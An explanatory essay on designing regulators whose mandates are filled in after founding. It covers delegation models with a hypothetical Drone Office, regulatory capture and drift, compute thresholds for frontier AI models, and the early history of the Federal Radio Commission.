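# How to design a regulator whose mandate must be filled in after its founding

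## What does it mean to found a regulator before its mandate is known?

A regulator is a public body that makes and enforces rules for an activity, such as broadcasting, medicine or air travel. Its authority comes from a founding statute, the law that creates it or first puts it in charge of a subject. Legislators usually write such laws after some harm has occurred, when they can describe what they want to stop. Occasionally they set up a regulator earlier, while the activity is still changing fast. They write down a purpose and some powers, and leave the agency, ministers, judges and later legislatures to supply the rest. Modern governments often delegate, meaning they hand binding decisions to another body, but the founders of these regulators delegate more than usual and know less about what they are delegating.

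### The parts of a mandate

A regulator's mandate is what the law requires it to do. It has five parts: the subject matter (which things and people the law covers), the standard (the test the regulator applies to them), the powers (what it may do when something fails the test), the procedure (the steps it must take before it decides) and the resources (its money and staff). A legislature can decide separately whether to fix each part at the founding or leave it open.

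An invented case makes the choice easier to see. Suppose a legislature founds a Drone Office at a time when only hobbyists fly drones.

| Part | Fixed at the founding | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Drones heavier than 2 kg | Drones, and any other aircraft the minister adds to a list |
| Standard | No flight within 30 metres of a person | No flight that endangers the public |
| Powers | Fines up to a stated sum | Any measure the Office thinks necessary for safety |
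| Procedure | General rules only, after public comment | Rules or individual orders, as the Office prefers |
| Resources | A set fee for every drone | Whatever the legislature votes each year |

The 2 kg line is a coverage threshold, a number above which duties apply. The minister's list is an amendable list. "Endangers the public" is an open standard, a broad test whose meaning people settle as they apply it. A threshold is easy to obey but becomes outdated when drones get lighter. An open standard can last for a century, but it gives an honest operator very little idea of what to do in practice.

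Real statutes combine entries from both columns. Lawson and Postell (2023) point out in *Against the Chenery II “Doctrine”* that the American Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can set pollution standards only by general rule, while the commission that decides workplace safety disputes can impose sanctions only through orders in individual cases. Resources attract the least argument at a founding, but a shortage of them can undo the other four parts. For example, a Drone Office with sweeping powers but only three inspectors has a small mandate in practice.

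### Six ways to fill a gap

Suppose the legislature chose the right-hand column. Five years later a company starts delivering parcels by drone, and its shortest route crosses a school playground. The legislators never considered whether such a flight endangers the public.

The Office could make a rule by publishing a draft that bans flights over schools during lessons, inviting comments from anyone, and then issuing a final version that binds every operator. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), the general American law on agency procedure, requires an agency to publish its legal authority for a proposed rule and either the rule's terms or a description of the issues. The process is slow, but Gersen (2011) notes in *Designing Agencies* that the delay is useful because it lets legislators and the public watch what the agency is doing.

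Or the Office could wait for the company to apply for a licence, then refuse it and give reasons. The refusal binds only that company, but the next applicant will read it. The best-known defence of this method is a 1947 decision of the U.S. Supreme Court, *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises American financial markets, was overseeing the reorganisation of a utility holding company. While the plans were pending, the company's managers bought preferred stock that would have turned into more than 10 per cent of the new company's common stock. They hid nothing, and no rule forbade it. The Commission refused to let them profit. Its first order relied on principles it believed judges had laid down. The Court rejected that order in 1943 because judges had not laid down those principles. The Commission then reached the same result by applying the broad standards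 in its own statute, and in 1947 the Court upheld it.

The Court's reasoning applies directly to unfinished mandates. An agency should prefer general rules where it can, the justices wrote, but it may have to decide case by case when it could not have foreseen a problem, when the problem varies too much for any rule, or when it has too little experience to turn a tentative view into a fixed one, because "some principles must await their own development." The managers objected that they had learned of the standard only after buying their shares. The Court replied that every first case has this effect, and that an agency must weigh it against the harm of letting the statute's purpose fail. *Chenery* suits a young regulator well because such a regulator is nearly always short of experience, but the first firms to test a boundary are held to a standard that only later firms can know in advance.

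Guidance is quicker than either method. The Office might publish a note, or a longer code, saying it will treat a drone with a parachute as safe over a playground. An operator may in principle take a different approach and argue that it is safe, though most will not bother. American law exempts policy statements and interpretations from the comment process, but many agencies have invited comments on them anyway. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, observed that these documents are at times barely distinguishable from binding rules.

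The remaining methods take the decision away from the regulator. If the statute allows it, a minister can issue regulations that add school grounds to a list of protected places. When the company sues, a court can rule on whether "endangers" means that injury is likely or merely possible, and the Office must then follow that ruling. The legislature can also pass a new statute, usually after an accident. More than one of these institutions may act on the same gap. The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as Gersen recounts, denied for many years that it had any power over tobacco, then claimed that it did. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that it did not, and Congress granted it that power by statute in 2009.

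### The Collingridge dilemma

A legislature could avoid much of this by waiting until it knew what drones would do. The standard reason for not waiting comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) lays out his argument. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have them and be able to change it. Early on, they can change the technology but don't know enough about its harms. By the time they do, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow."

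Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or leaded petrol. Decades later the damage was visible, but other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds that a widely used technology also becomes politically harder to change, because more people have an interest in keeping it as it is.

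Collingridge's main remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and easily and undo it with little difficulty. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), list other remedies that later writers have neglected, including keeping several technical options open and managing how deeply any one becomes entrenched. The same advice applies to a regulator's founding statute, which is also a decision made in ignorance. For example, an amendable list is easier to correct than a definition that only a new law can change.

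Croy reasonably objects that making mistakes easy to correct takes money and effort, and that early on nobody can work out how much of this is worthwhile. The mistakes may turn out to be trivial, or the problem may be too urgent for a cautious design. The objection also applies to regulators, whose flexibility has the further drawback of making rules less predictable. A firm that cannot tell what next year's rule will be may put off a harmless investment.

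The dilemma does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes, often where a new technology did harm through a familiar mechanism. A new engine, for example, still emits known gases whose effects regulators understand. Failures in civil aviation and nuclear power were less predictable, but a small number of competent operators could build precautions into their equipment and routines. The article finds control hardest when the causal mechanism is new, the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or the technology's capabilities are diffuse and hard to define.

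### Frontier models and training compute

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have all three of those difficulties. They can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Developers train a model by running large amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the text well. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers adopted this measure because big training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which governments can track, and because developers can roughly forecast a model's performance from its compute and data. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its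 training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. An American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶.

Legislators can use a compute figure to identify which models to worry about, but they can learn very little from it about which harms to expect. Forecasts based on compute predict a model's average error, and particular abilities sometimes appear that nobody forecast. The same general ability can help a chemistry student or a poisoner. Caputo lists biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, mass persuasion and the loss of human control over AI among regulators' fears. Even advocates of regulation conceded at the time that they were preparing for such harms before they had occurred. Legislators therefore can't get far with the usual drafting method of listing injuries people have already suffered.

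The threshold can also become outdated. "Reasoning" models gain ability from computation they perform while answering, which a count of training operations may not include. The AI Act's wording can become outdated too. The Act applies to "models", which was a sensible term when its drafters chose it, but Caputo notes that "systems" and "agents" built around models may become the larger source of risk.

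### Capture and drift

These are reasons to leave much of the mandate open. But whoever fills in the gaps can do it badly, and the failure people suspect first is capture, which steadily shifts regulation away from the public's interest and towards the regulated industry's. For example, delivery companies have captured the Drone Office if they press it year after year into waiving its safety rules while injuries increase.

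Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people make the charge of capture far too easily. Showing that an industry gained from a regulation proves little, since it may have benefited by accident or as a by-product of a rule that protects everyone. They ask for an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry, and action by the industry that was intended to cause the shift and effective enough to explain a good part of it.

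In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer and later attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older such a commission got, the more inclined it would be to "take the business and railroad view of things." Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of regulatory capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted it.

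They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced entirely. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy because most complaints of capture come with a demand for abolition.

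An unfinished mandate makes capture harder to detect. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that we measure the public interest by what the legislature wrote into law, and call it capture when special interests pull policy away from that. This works well enough when a statute has definite goals, but if the founders wrote only "the public interest", there is little to measure policy against, and the industry may have helped decide what the phrase means.

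Regulation can also depart from its original purpose without pressure from industry. Bureaucratic drift is an agency's own movement away from what the enacting legislature wanted. For example, the Drone Office's staff, who are all keen pilots, might approve flights that the legislators would have refused. Coalitional drift comes from a later legislature or government, as when a new majority orders the Office to put drone exports ahead of safety. (Gersen calls this "legislative drift"; *A Race for the Regs*, by MacDonald and McGrath, uses "coalitional drift".) Precautions against one kind of drift can worsen the other. Gersen reports that legislators who fear their successors may insulate an agency from political control, but insulated staff have more room to follow their own preferences.

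Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, define policy drift as a change in a policy's effects caused by changes in the world while its rules stay the same. A minimum wage that isn't linked to inflation buys less each year. In the drone case, manufacturers learn to build a dangerous machine that weighs 1.9 kg. Galvin and Hacker treat reinterpreting an ambiguous rule as a different process. They also stress that drift is often deliberate. A group that dislikes a law can block updates to it, which is easier than repealing it and much harder for voters to trace.

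### Judging a mandate by its history

These failures suggest three questions to ask of any regulator whose founders left its mandate unfinished. Could its mandate cover new problems, or did each one require a new statute? Did the regulator keep its purpose as staff and governments changed? And whom did it serve? A regulator can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A Drone Office that extends its rules to cargo balloons has covered a new problem, but if drone companies asked for the extension to hurt a rival, the public may be worse off.

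Four regulators have histories long or detailed enough to help answer these questions. In 1927 Congress told a new radio commission to license stations according to "public convenience, interest, or necessity" but did not define the phrase. President Nixon assembled the EPA in 1970 from parts of existing departments, and Congress later passed most of the statutes the agency now enforces. The FDA gained limited authority over medical devices in 1938 and much broader authority in 1976. Ofcom, the United Kingdom's communications regulator, became responsible for online safety under a 2023 Act that leaves much of the detail to codes that Ofcom drafts.

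All four mandates are still in force, which limits what anyone can learn from them, because the sample leaves out agencies that were abolished. Gersen points out that governments often close or restructure agencies, contrary to the common belief that agencies last forever. One abolished agency is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business. Carpenter and Moss consider it the American case that comes closest to meeting their full standard of proof for capture, though they have doubts even there. If the abolished agencies had the same clauses in their statutes, those clauses do not explain why the others survived.

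Berry and Gersen, in *Agency Design and Political Control* (2017), raise a further difficulty with studying agencies one at a time. An agency's structure rarely changes, so its history offers no comparison with the same agency under a different design, and there is no common scale for comparing a clean-air rule with a merger decision. They addressed both problems by comparing the distribution of federal money across many agencies, and found that the extent to which political appointees filled senior posts affected how far an agency responded to politics. Nobody has a similar measure for how well a mandate adapts. A close history can still show how a particular clause worked, who used it and what happened next, but not that the clause is why the agency survived.

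## When does it pay to delegate under uncertainty, and what goes wrong later?

A legislature gains from delegation when the agency learns something useful after the law has passed, and loses when the agency uses its freedom to pursue its own aims. Political scientists usually study this trade-off with a spatial model, which places every possible result on a line and measures how far it is from what the legislature and the agency each wanted.

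### Delegation in numbers

Take the Drone Office again, and let the line measure how much flying goes on near people. Zero is the amount the legislature wants. Below zero, useful parcels go undelivered, and above it too many people get hurt. The result depends on how permissive the rules are (x) and on a shock (ω), which covers everything the legislators could not foresee, such as the price of batteries:

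result = x + ω

The shock is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The legislature's loss is the square of the result's distance from zero, so a miss of 0.4 causes four times the loss of a miss of 0.2. The Office sees the shock before it sets the rules, but its keen pilots want more flying than the legislature does, so they aim for a result of b = 0.3.

If the legislature fixes x in the statute, its best choice is 0, and the result then equals the shock ω. The expected loss is the average of ω² between −1 and 1, or about 0.333.

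With full discretion, the Office offsets the shock exactly and adds its own preference, setting x = 0.3 − ω. The result is always 0.3, so the loss is always 0.09. A fixed policy gives a loss of 1/3 whatever b is. The legislature therefore does much better by delegating, even to an Office that disagrees with it, because the Office knows the shock and the legislature doesn't. In general, the loss under full discretion is b², so full delegation beats none as long as b is below √(1/3), about 0.577.

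A limit on the Office's choice does better still. Economists call this interval delegation: the agency may choose any policy within a range. Suppose the statute allows any x up to 0.7. The cap matters only when the shock is below −0.4, since only then does the Office want rules looser than 0.7. If the shock is −0.8, for example, the Office would like x = 1.1 but has to stop at 0.7, and the result is −0.1 instead of 0.3. Over all the shocks for which the cap binds, the result runs evenly from −0.3 to 0.3, with an average loss of 0.03. Those shocks have a probability of 0.3, and for the rest the loss is 0.09 as before:

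0.3 × 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.072

If b is below 1, the best cap is 1 − b. A small increase in the cap changes the results only for shocks at which the cap binds, so the legislature should keep raising it while those results average below zero. With a cap of c, those results range from c − 1 to b, and their average is zero when c = 1 − b. The expected loss is then b² − ⅔b³.

| Result the Office wants (b) | Legislature fixes policy | Full discretion | Discretion up to 1 − b |
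|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.072 |
| 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.360 | 0.216 |
| 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.810 | 0.324 |

When b is 0.6, a legislature that considers only full delegation or none will keep the decision for itself. It would do better to delegate with a cap of 0.4, which cuts its loss by a third. Actual statutes contain such limits. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) describes a law that lets an agency set farm price supports only between 60 and 90 per cent of parity, a benchmark price for crops.

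Two general rules follow. Under the ally principle, a legislature should give more discretion to an agency whose aims are closer to its own, and here the cap rises as b falls. Under the uncertainty principle, it should give more discretion when it knows less about what will happen. If shocks run from −2 to 2, the legislature's expected loss is 1.333 under a fixed policy but still only 0.09 under full discretion. The uncertainty principle is the formal argument for founding a regulator of a new technology with an open mandate.

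### What the legislature has to know

These rules can fail when the model's assumptions change. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, took the standard model, which they trace to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1984 work, and let the shock take only a finite number of values. The ally principle then failed for small changes in b when b was of intermediate size, and the uncertainty principle could also fail. Squaring the loss makes the legislature averse to risk, but Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on risk aversion. They were more worried that researchers had kept to one narrow set of assumptions and so tested some of the less plausible reasons for delegating.

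One such assumption is that the legislature knows the range of possible shocks, though not the shock itself, and this fits unfinished mandates poorly. Suppose the legislature sets the cap of 0.7 because it expects shocks between −1 and 1, but the true range is −2 to 2. Its expected loss is then about 0.239, against 0.09 with no cap, an increase of 0.149. If it had been right about the range, the cap would have reduced its expected loss by 0.018. Tight limits therefore suit subjects where the range of shocks is known. For a technology that nobody understands yet, a limit that is too wide is safer than one that is too tight, unless the agency's aims are far from the legislature's.

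The legislature also has to know b, which is hard before it has appointed anyone to the agency. Laussel and Long (2019) studied voters who write a constitution without knowing what future politicians will want. Greater uncertainty about the world again widened the best range of discretion. But because the politicians might lean either way, the voters did best with a floor as well as a cap.

### Where expertise comes from

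Above all, the model assumes that the Office already understands drones, but on the day of its founding it may employ nobody who does. An Office that cannot see the shock will set x = 0.3, and the legislature's expected loss rises to 0.423. This is worse than if the legislature had fixed the policy itself, because delegating adds the agency's bias to the original uncertainty.

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, asked why an official would bother to become an expert. Much of what a good regulator knows, such as the details of the agency's records and procedures, is worth little in any other job. An official who spends years learning it has wasted the effort if he is then dismissed, or if his superiors use the knowledge for policies he dislikes. Officials who foresee this won't learn it.

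Their model has two kinds of official. Zealots care about policy, while slackers care only about pay, and government pays less than outside jobs. In the first period, the legislature sets a range of discretion, and the official decides whether to invest in expertise and then makes policy. Afterwards, the official either leaves or tries to stay, but may lose the job even when trying to stay. The legislature then sets a new range for the second period, knowing whether the official has become an expert.

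The relationship between a legislature and its officials can settle into two patterns. In one, nobody learns anything, the legislature allows no discretion, and every official leaves after one period. In the other, which Gailmard and Patty call "politicized competence", zealots become experts and try to stay, and the legislature rewards them with control over the policies they care about. Slackers never invest in expertise, because discretion is worth nothing to them. Neither pattern produces neutral experts who faithfully carry out the legislature's wishes, so the legislature gets either experts with views of their own or no experts.

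The second pattern needs both discretion and a secure career. Officials who can easily lose their jobs won't make the effort to learn, even if they are promised wide discretion later. The pattern also fails when outside pay is much too high, when learning takes too much effort, or when officials' aims are so far from the legislature's that it won't risk giving them any freedom. Expertise can also disappear when zealots are too common, because each can leave and rely on an equally committed successor to do the work. When a policy's effects are fairly certain, the legislature is better off with clerks rather than experts.

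The legislature never gives a newcomer more discretion than an experienced expert, and usually gives less, because the newcomer may turn out to be a slacker. A founding statute could likewise widen a new regulator's powers as its staff learn the subject. But if its initial powers are too narrow, the people worth keeping will go elsewhere.

Gailmard and Patty assume that the legislature cannot reward or punish an official for results, which rules out one obvious alternative. Their argument also requires that at least some of the official's expertise be worthless outside government. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) found that the pay and promotion rules that keep motivated experts are quite different when private firms will pay for what officials have learned. Firms are likely to do so in a young technical industry, where someone who cares nothing for public policy might join the regulator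 intending to master the subject and leave for a company, and job security would do little to keep them.

### Control by procedure

If expert officials have their own aims, the legislature needs some way to restrain them after it delegates. In the United States it cannot count on passing a second law, because overturning an agency's decision normally requires the agreement of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. Epstein and O'Halloran represent the preferred policies of these three as points on a map. Any policy inside the triangle that joins the points is safe, because moving it would make at least one of the three worse off. The agency can therefore choose the policy in the triangle closest to its own wishes, even if that is some way from what lawmakers agreed when they delegated.

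Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in the late 1980s that legislators deal with this problem in advance by setting the agency's procedures. The founding statute can require an agency to consult certain groups, consider certain evidence or report before it acts. For example, the drone statute might entitle residents' associations to see every draft rule and make operators prove that a route is safe. Neither clause sets the amount of flying, but both tilt the agency's decisions towards residents, which political scientists call stacking the deck.

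Procedure also saves legislators work. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared "police patrols", in which legislators look for trouble through hearings and investigations, with "fire alarms", in which they wait for a harmed group to complain. With fire alarms, a legislator who knows nothing about drones can still supervise the Drone Office by listening to angry residents. Similarly, Caputo (2025) notes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that a court unable to judge whether an expert decision was correct can still check whether the agency gave its reasons and considered the whole record.

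The evidence that procedures favour the intended groups is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined public comments on a reform of doctors' fees under Medicare, the American health programme for older people. If Congress had designed the procedures to favour the doctors whom the reform was meant to benefit, the agency should have been most responsive to them. It was more responsive to the doctors who expected cuts. The article concludes that Congress did not exercise influence through the comment process, but does not conclude that Congress had little influence overall.

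Legislators' inaction is also hard to interpret. Weingast and Mark Moran pointed out that if an agency fears punishment enough to obey, Congress never has to punish it, and an outsider sees the same inaction as when Congress has lost interest. This defended the theory against the objection that Congress rarely disciplines agencies, but also made it harder to test.

Fire alarms raise a further problem when the subject is new, because someone has to sound them. Residents under a noisy flight path know who is bothering them, but people whom a technology will harm in ten years, or in ways they cannot trace, have no association for the statute to name, while the manufacturers probably do.

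### Insulation and its price

Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle replied to McCubbins, Noll and Weingast in 1989 that whatever keeps an agency obedient to the present legislature will also keep it obedient to the next one, which may want something else. Founders can guard against this coalitional drift with long terms of office and independent funding, but these protections also give the agency more room to depart from the founders' aims, which is known as bureaucratic drift.

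The drone model gives a rough idea of this trade-off. Suppose the Office has full discretion. If the founders insulate it, its staff always aim for 0.3 and the founders always lose 0.09. If they leave it under political control, it aims for zero while their party governs, and they lose nothing. When the opposition governs, it aims for 0.8 and they lose 0.64. Insulation is then better for the founders if they expect the opposition to govern more than about 14 per cent of the time. With a milder opposition that aimed for 0.4, the figure would be 56 per cent. Founders who expect to stay in power, or who don't much mind their rivals' views, should prefer control.

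Horn and Shepsle's trade-off is real, but less rigid than this suggests. Gailmard and Patty argue that secure careers also produce expertise, so insulation gives founders more than protection against their rivals. Some devices also restrain both kinds of drift at once. For example, a statute that fixed the exact amount of flying would bind the Office's staff and a future minister equally, but it would leave no room to adapt.

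For a regulator with an unfinished mandate, a deeper objection is that the trade-off counts any departure from the founders' wishes as a loss. If the founders did not know what drones would do, a later legislature that orders a change may know more than they did. Insulation protects the agency from that correction as well as from sabotage.

### Agencies designed to fail

Terry Moe, an American political scientist, offered a bleaker explanation, that agencies work badly because their opponents help to design them. A law usually needs votes from people who dislike it, and they ask for concessions in return. Opponents of a Drone Office might vote for one if they could write its founding statute to make it struggle, with a divided board, short deadlines, a tiny budget and a right of appeal against every decision.

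An agency's supporters may also damage it. Because they fear losing power, they spell out in the statute exactly what the agency must do, leaving little for a hostile government to redirect. Moe, whom Epstein and O'Halloran quote, concluded that legislators knowingly burden agencies with "cumbersome, complicated, technically inappropriate structures". When a mandate has to grow, these precautions could be as harmful as the obstacles opponents build in.

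It is difficult to prove that anyone intended an agency to fail. A clause that requires public hearings before every rule might be a trap, but it could equally be a fire alarm of the kind McCubbins and Schwartz described, or an ordinary attempt to be fair to the people affected. The text is the same in each case, so to show sabotage a historian would need to know who asked for the clause and what they expected it to do.

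Not every policy area has committed opponents. Epstein and O'Halloran mention airline safety, where legislators and presidents largely agree in wanting fewer crashes at a tolerable cost to airlines. Moe's account fits best where a well-organised group stands to lose from the agency's success.

### What legislatures actually write

Epstein and O'Halloran tested the theory of delegation on 257 major American laws passed between 1947 and 1992. Using a published summary of each law, they counted its main provisions and calculated the share that gave the executive branch a decision to make. They also checked for 14 kinds of constraint, including time limits, spending limits, required consultations and appeals. A law's discretion score is the share of its provisions that delegate, reduced by the fraction of the 14 constraints it contains. For example, if 20 of a law's 40 provisions delegate and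 it contains 7 of the constraints, its score is 50 per cent reduced by half, or 25 per cent.

Discretion averaged about 18 per cent. Twenty-five laws delegated nothing, many of them on taxes, pensions or the minimum wage, and only nine scored above 50 per cent. Discretion was about four percentage points lower when one party held the presidency and another controlled at least one chamber of Congress, which fits the ally principle. It was higher in laws from committees that held more hearings, which Epstein and O'Halloran used as a sign of a complex subject. It was also higher when the committee's views differed from its party's, perhaps because other members trusted an agency more than they trusted their colleagues.

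Their explanation is more political than the spatial model. Legislators want re-election, so they keep the decisions that earn them gratitude, such as those on tax breaks, and delegate those that can bring only blame, such as those on airline safety. On this view, a legislature may delegate regulation of a frightening new technology for reasons that have little to do with the agency's expertise.

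The scoring counts every provision the same, which is a weakness here. A clause telling an agency to act in "the public interest" can govern an industry for decades, but it adds no more to the score than a clause about the form of an annual report. The number of hearings is also a doubtful measure. Committees hold hearings to find out who supports a bill as well as to learn about the subject, and they can hardly hold many on a problem that nobody has noticed.

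In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), Huber and Shipan argue that legislators write more detailed laws when their aims are further from those of the officials who will apply them, and that differences in detail are systematic enough to predict. They compared health-policy and labour laws from different countries. The American part covers state laws over a two-year period, so that the legislatures differed while much else stayed the same. They also check rival explanations, such as how close elections were and whether control of the government had recently changed hands. In one of their cases, Ireland and Germany both legislated against sexual harassment, but Ireland's law was precise and Germany's left much open to interpretation.

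Wikisum's *Deliberate discretion*, a set of anonymous study notes on the book of the same name, explains that Huber and Shipan measured how detailed a law was by its length. Longer laws mostly contained instructions about policy. Instructions about procedure were less common, especially in Europe, which suggests that procedure is a smaller part of legislative control than McCubbins, Noll and Weingast thought. But length is a crude measure. A law may be short because the legislature trusted the officials, or because it had too few staff to write a long one.

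We therefore learn little from either study about subjects that nobody yet understands. Pensions, health care and labour disputes were familiar when legislatures wrote these laws, so a legislator could at least imagine a detailed statute in place of the vague one. Both studies also measure discretion on the day a law passed, which leaves out what the agency later did with it. One of the highest scores in Epstein and O'Halloran's sample belongs to the law that founded NASA, the American space agency, in 1958, a year after the first satellite. We cannot tell from the score whether Congress gave NASA so much freedom because it trusted the engineers or because it did not know what else to write.

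## How did American radio regulators give content to "the public interest"?

The United States had a radio law before it had a radio regulator. The Radio Act of 1912 required every transmitter to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor, but Congress wrote it with ships and private messages in mind, and broadcasting to the public began only around 1920. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943) summarizes what went wrong. At first, all broadcasters shared two frequencies. By November 1925, almost 600 stations filled every channel of a much larger band, and 175 applicants were waiting.

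Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, tried to make room by assigning stations frequencies, power levels and hours, but the courts decided that he had no authority to do so. One ruling held that he could not refuse a licence just because a new station would interfere with an old one. Another, in April 1926, held that a station could ignore its assigned frequency. The acting Attorney General agreed in July, and Hoover gave up the next day. Almost 200 new stations opened over the following seven months, on whatever frequencies they liked. In the Court's words, "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard." The 1912 Act gave the Secretary no discretion to correct this policy drift.

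The Radio Act of February 1927 instead created a Federal Radio Commission of five members, one from each of five regional zones, and let it decide who could broadcast according to "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Congress did not define the phrase. *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation* (Brotman, 2017) repeats a story that the drafters were stuck until a young lawyer on loan from the Interstate Commerce Commission suggested the wording of that agency's statute.

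The Act also forbade the Commission to censor programmes, so it had to choose between speakers without controlling what they said. Henry Bellows, one of the first commissioners, called this "a rather appalling responsibility" in a speech that the Federal Radio Commission (1927) printed in its first annual report. The Commission had 732 stations to fit on 89 wavelengths, and Bellows wondered how anyone could weigh jazz orchestras against lectures on the diseases of hogs.

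### A one-year commission

Congress expected the Commission to clear up the interference and then hand licensing back to the Department of Commerce. The Commission would issue licences for one year from its first meeting, on 15 March 1927, and after that would mostly hear appeals.

With a year to run, the Federal Radio Commission had trouble attracting and keeping people. Louis Caldwell, its first general counsel, reported in *Three Years of Federal Radio Commission* (Caldwell, 1930) that ten men had held the five seats in three years, and three had held his own post in eighteen months. Some of this turnover was bad luck, since two of the original commissioners died in the autumn of 1927. But the Senate was also slow to confirm replacements, and for several months Eugene Sykes was the only living member it had confirmed.

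Congress gave the Commission no money at its founding, and according to museum.tv's *Federal Radio Commission* the commissioners did their own clerical work. The Federal Radio Commission (1928) reported that it had about $102,000 in the year to June 1928, almost half of it from the Department of Commerce's budget. It borrowed engineers and lawyers from other departments and had no legal division until that June. Gailmard and Patty's model, in which officials without secure careers don't bother to become experts, fits this period well.

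The deadline also brought the Commission back to Congress every year. The first extension, the U.S. Congress's *An Act Continuing for one year the powers and authority* (1928), became law twelve days after the original year ran out. It ended every commissioner's term the following February and limited broadcasting licences to three months. Caldwell complained of "gruelling inquisitions" by congressional committees and of constant pressure from senators and congressmen over particular cases.

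On 18 December 1929 Congress removed the end date on the Federal Radio Commission's term. The Federal Radio Commission (1930) said that its temporary status had restricted its hiring and planning. It had 57 staff in September 1928 and, according to the Federal Radio Commission (1931), 132 by the middle of 1931. Permanence probably helped, but it does not explain all the growth, because the Commission's funds had already reached about $295,000 for the fiscal year that began in July 1929, months before it became permanent.

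### The Davis Amendment

The 1928 extension also corrected the mandate. Southern politicians thought the Commission had neglected their region, and its own figures for June 1928 show why.

| Zone | Population (millions) | Area (thousand sq. miles) | Stations | Total power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (Northeast) | 27.4 | 129 | 128 | 228 |
| Second (Pennsylvania to Michigan and Kentucky) | 28.1 | 248 | 112 | 110 |
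| Third (South) | 28.1 | 762 | 116 | 60 |
| Fourth (Midwest) | 26.8 | 658 | 206 | 163 |
| Fifth (West) | 11.3 | 1,774 | 134 | 67 |

The South had slightly more people than the Northeast but about a quarter of its broadcasting power. The Commission said this was because the South had few stations when the Commission took office and sent in few applications. The Davis Amendment, named after a congressman, required the Commission to equalise the zones regardless of the cause. It had to give each zone, as nearly as possible, the same number of licences and frequencies and the same hours and power, and divide each zone's share among its states by population.

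The complaint was fair, but the formula was bad. It gave the West the same share as zones with more than twice its population. The amendment also required both equal power and equal reception, which was impossible because a radio signal covers an area and the zones differed so much in size. Zones could borrow one another's unused shares, but this hardly helped because almost none had anything to spare.

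The commissioners also disagreed about what Congress had ordered. Most thought the amendment required an immediate nationwide reshuffle, but Ira Robinson, the chairman, thought it required gradual changes as applications came in. By 1930 the Commission was assigning each type of station a value in units, so that it could add up what each state had.

Congress carried the amendment into the Communications Act of 1934 but repealed it in 1936 and restored the 1927 wording, which required a fair, efficient and equitable distribution. Kahn (1984), in *Documents of American Broadcasting*, calls the amendment "an administrative nightmare". Legislators had noticed a real failure within a year, which supports close oversight of a new regulator. But they replaced a vague standard with a precise one before they understood the subject, and the precise one stayed in law for eight years.

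### Which stations deserved a channel

To meet the quotas, the Commission first had to decide how many stations to keep. In the summer of 1928, under its General Order 32, it told 164 of about 700 stations to prove that their survival would serve the public interest. More than half of these were in the crowded Midwest. After two weeks of hearings, 81 escaped any penalty and 62 closed. Of the 62, the Commission closed 26 by its own decision, 32 had failed to defend themselves, and four gave up their licences.

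The Commission published the principles behind these decisions on 23 August, the same week it made them, so stations learned the detailed test only after the Commission had applied it to them. (The *Chenery* managers would later make the same complaint.) In the statement, which Kahn reprints, the Commission put listeners ahead of broadcasters and advertisers. It preferred having slightly fewer stations to having a lot of interference. It expected a station to keep to its frequency and a regular schedule, and not to duplicate what the neighbourhood already had. It thought a big-city station that mostly played commercial phonograph records was wasting a channel, because people could buy the records. Since there were too few channels for everyone, the Commission had to compare stations, and a quite useful station could still lose to a better one.

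A week later the Commission issued General Order 40, which divided the 90 channels available to American stations. It reserved forty of them, eight for each zone, as "cleared" channels, on which a single powerful station could reach distant farms at night without interference. Smaller stations shared the other fifty. The Commission limited power on the cleared channels to 25 kilowatts but allowed trials at 50. Robinson, who wanted a limit of 10 kilowatts, voted against the plan.

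In its 1929 *Great Lakes* decision, the Commission also said it thought a radio station was more like an electricity company, whose duty is to the people who receive its product, than a telephone company, which must carry anyone's message. A station therefore owed its audience a "well-rounded program" of music, religion, education, news and public discussion. A station that existed to spread one group's views, which the Commission called a propaganda station, served only some listeners and would get the less desirable channels.

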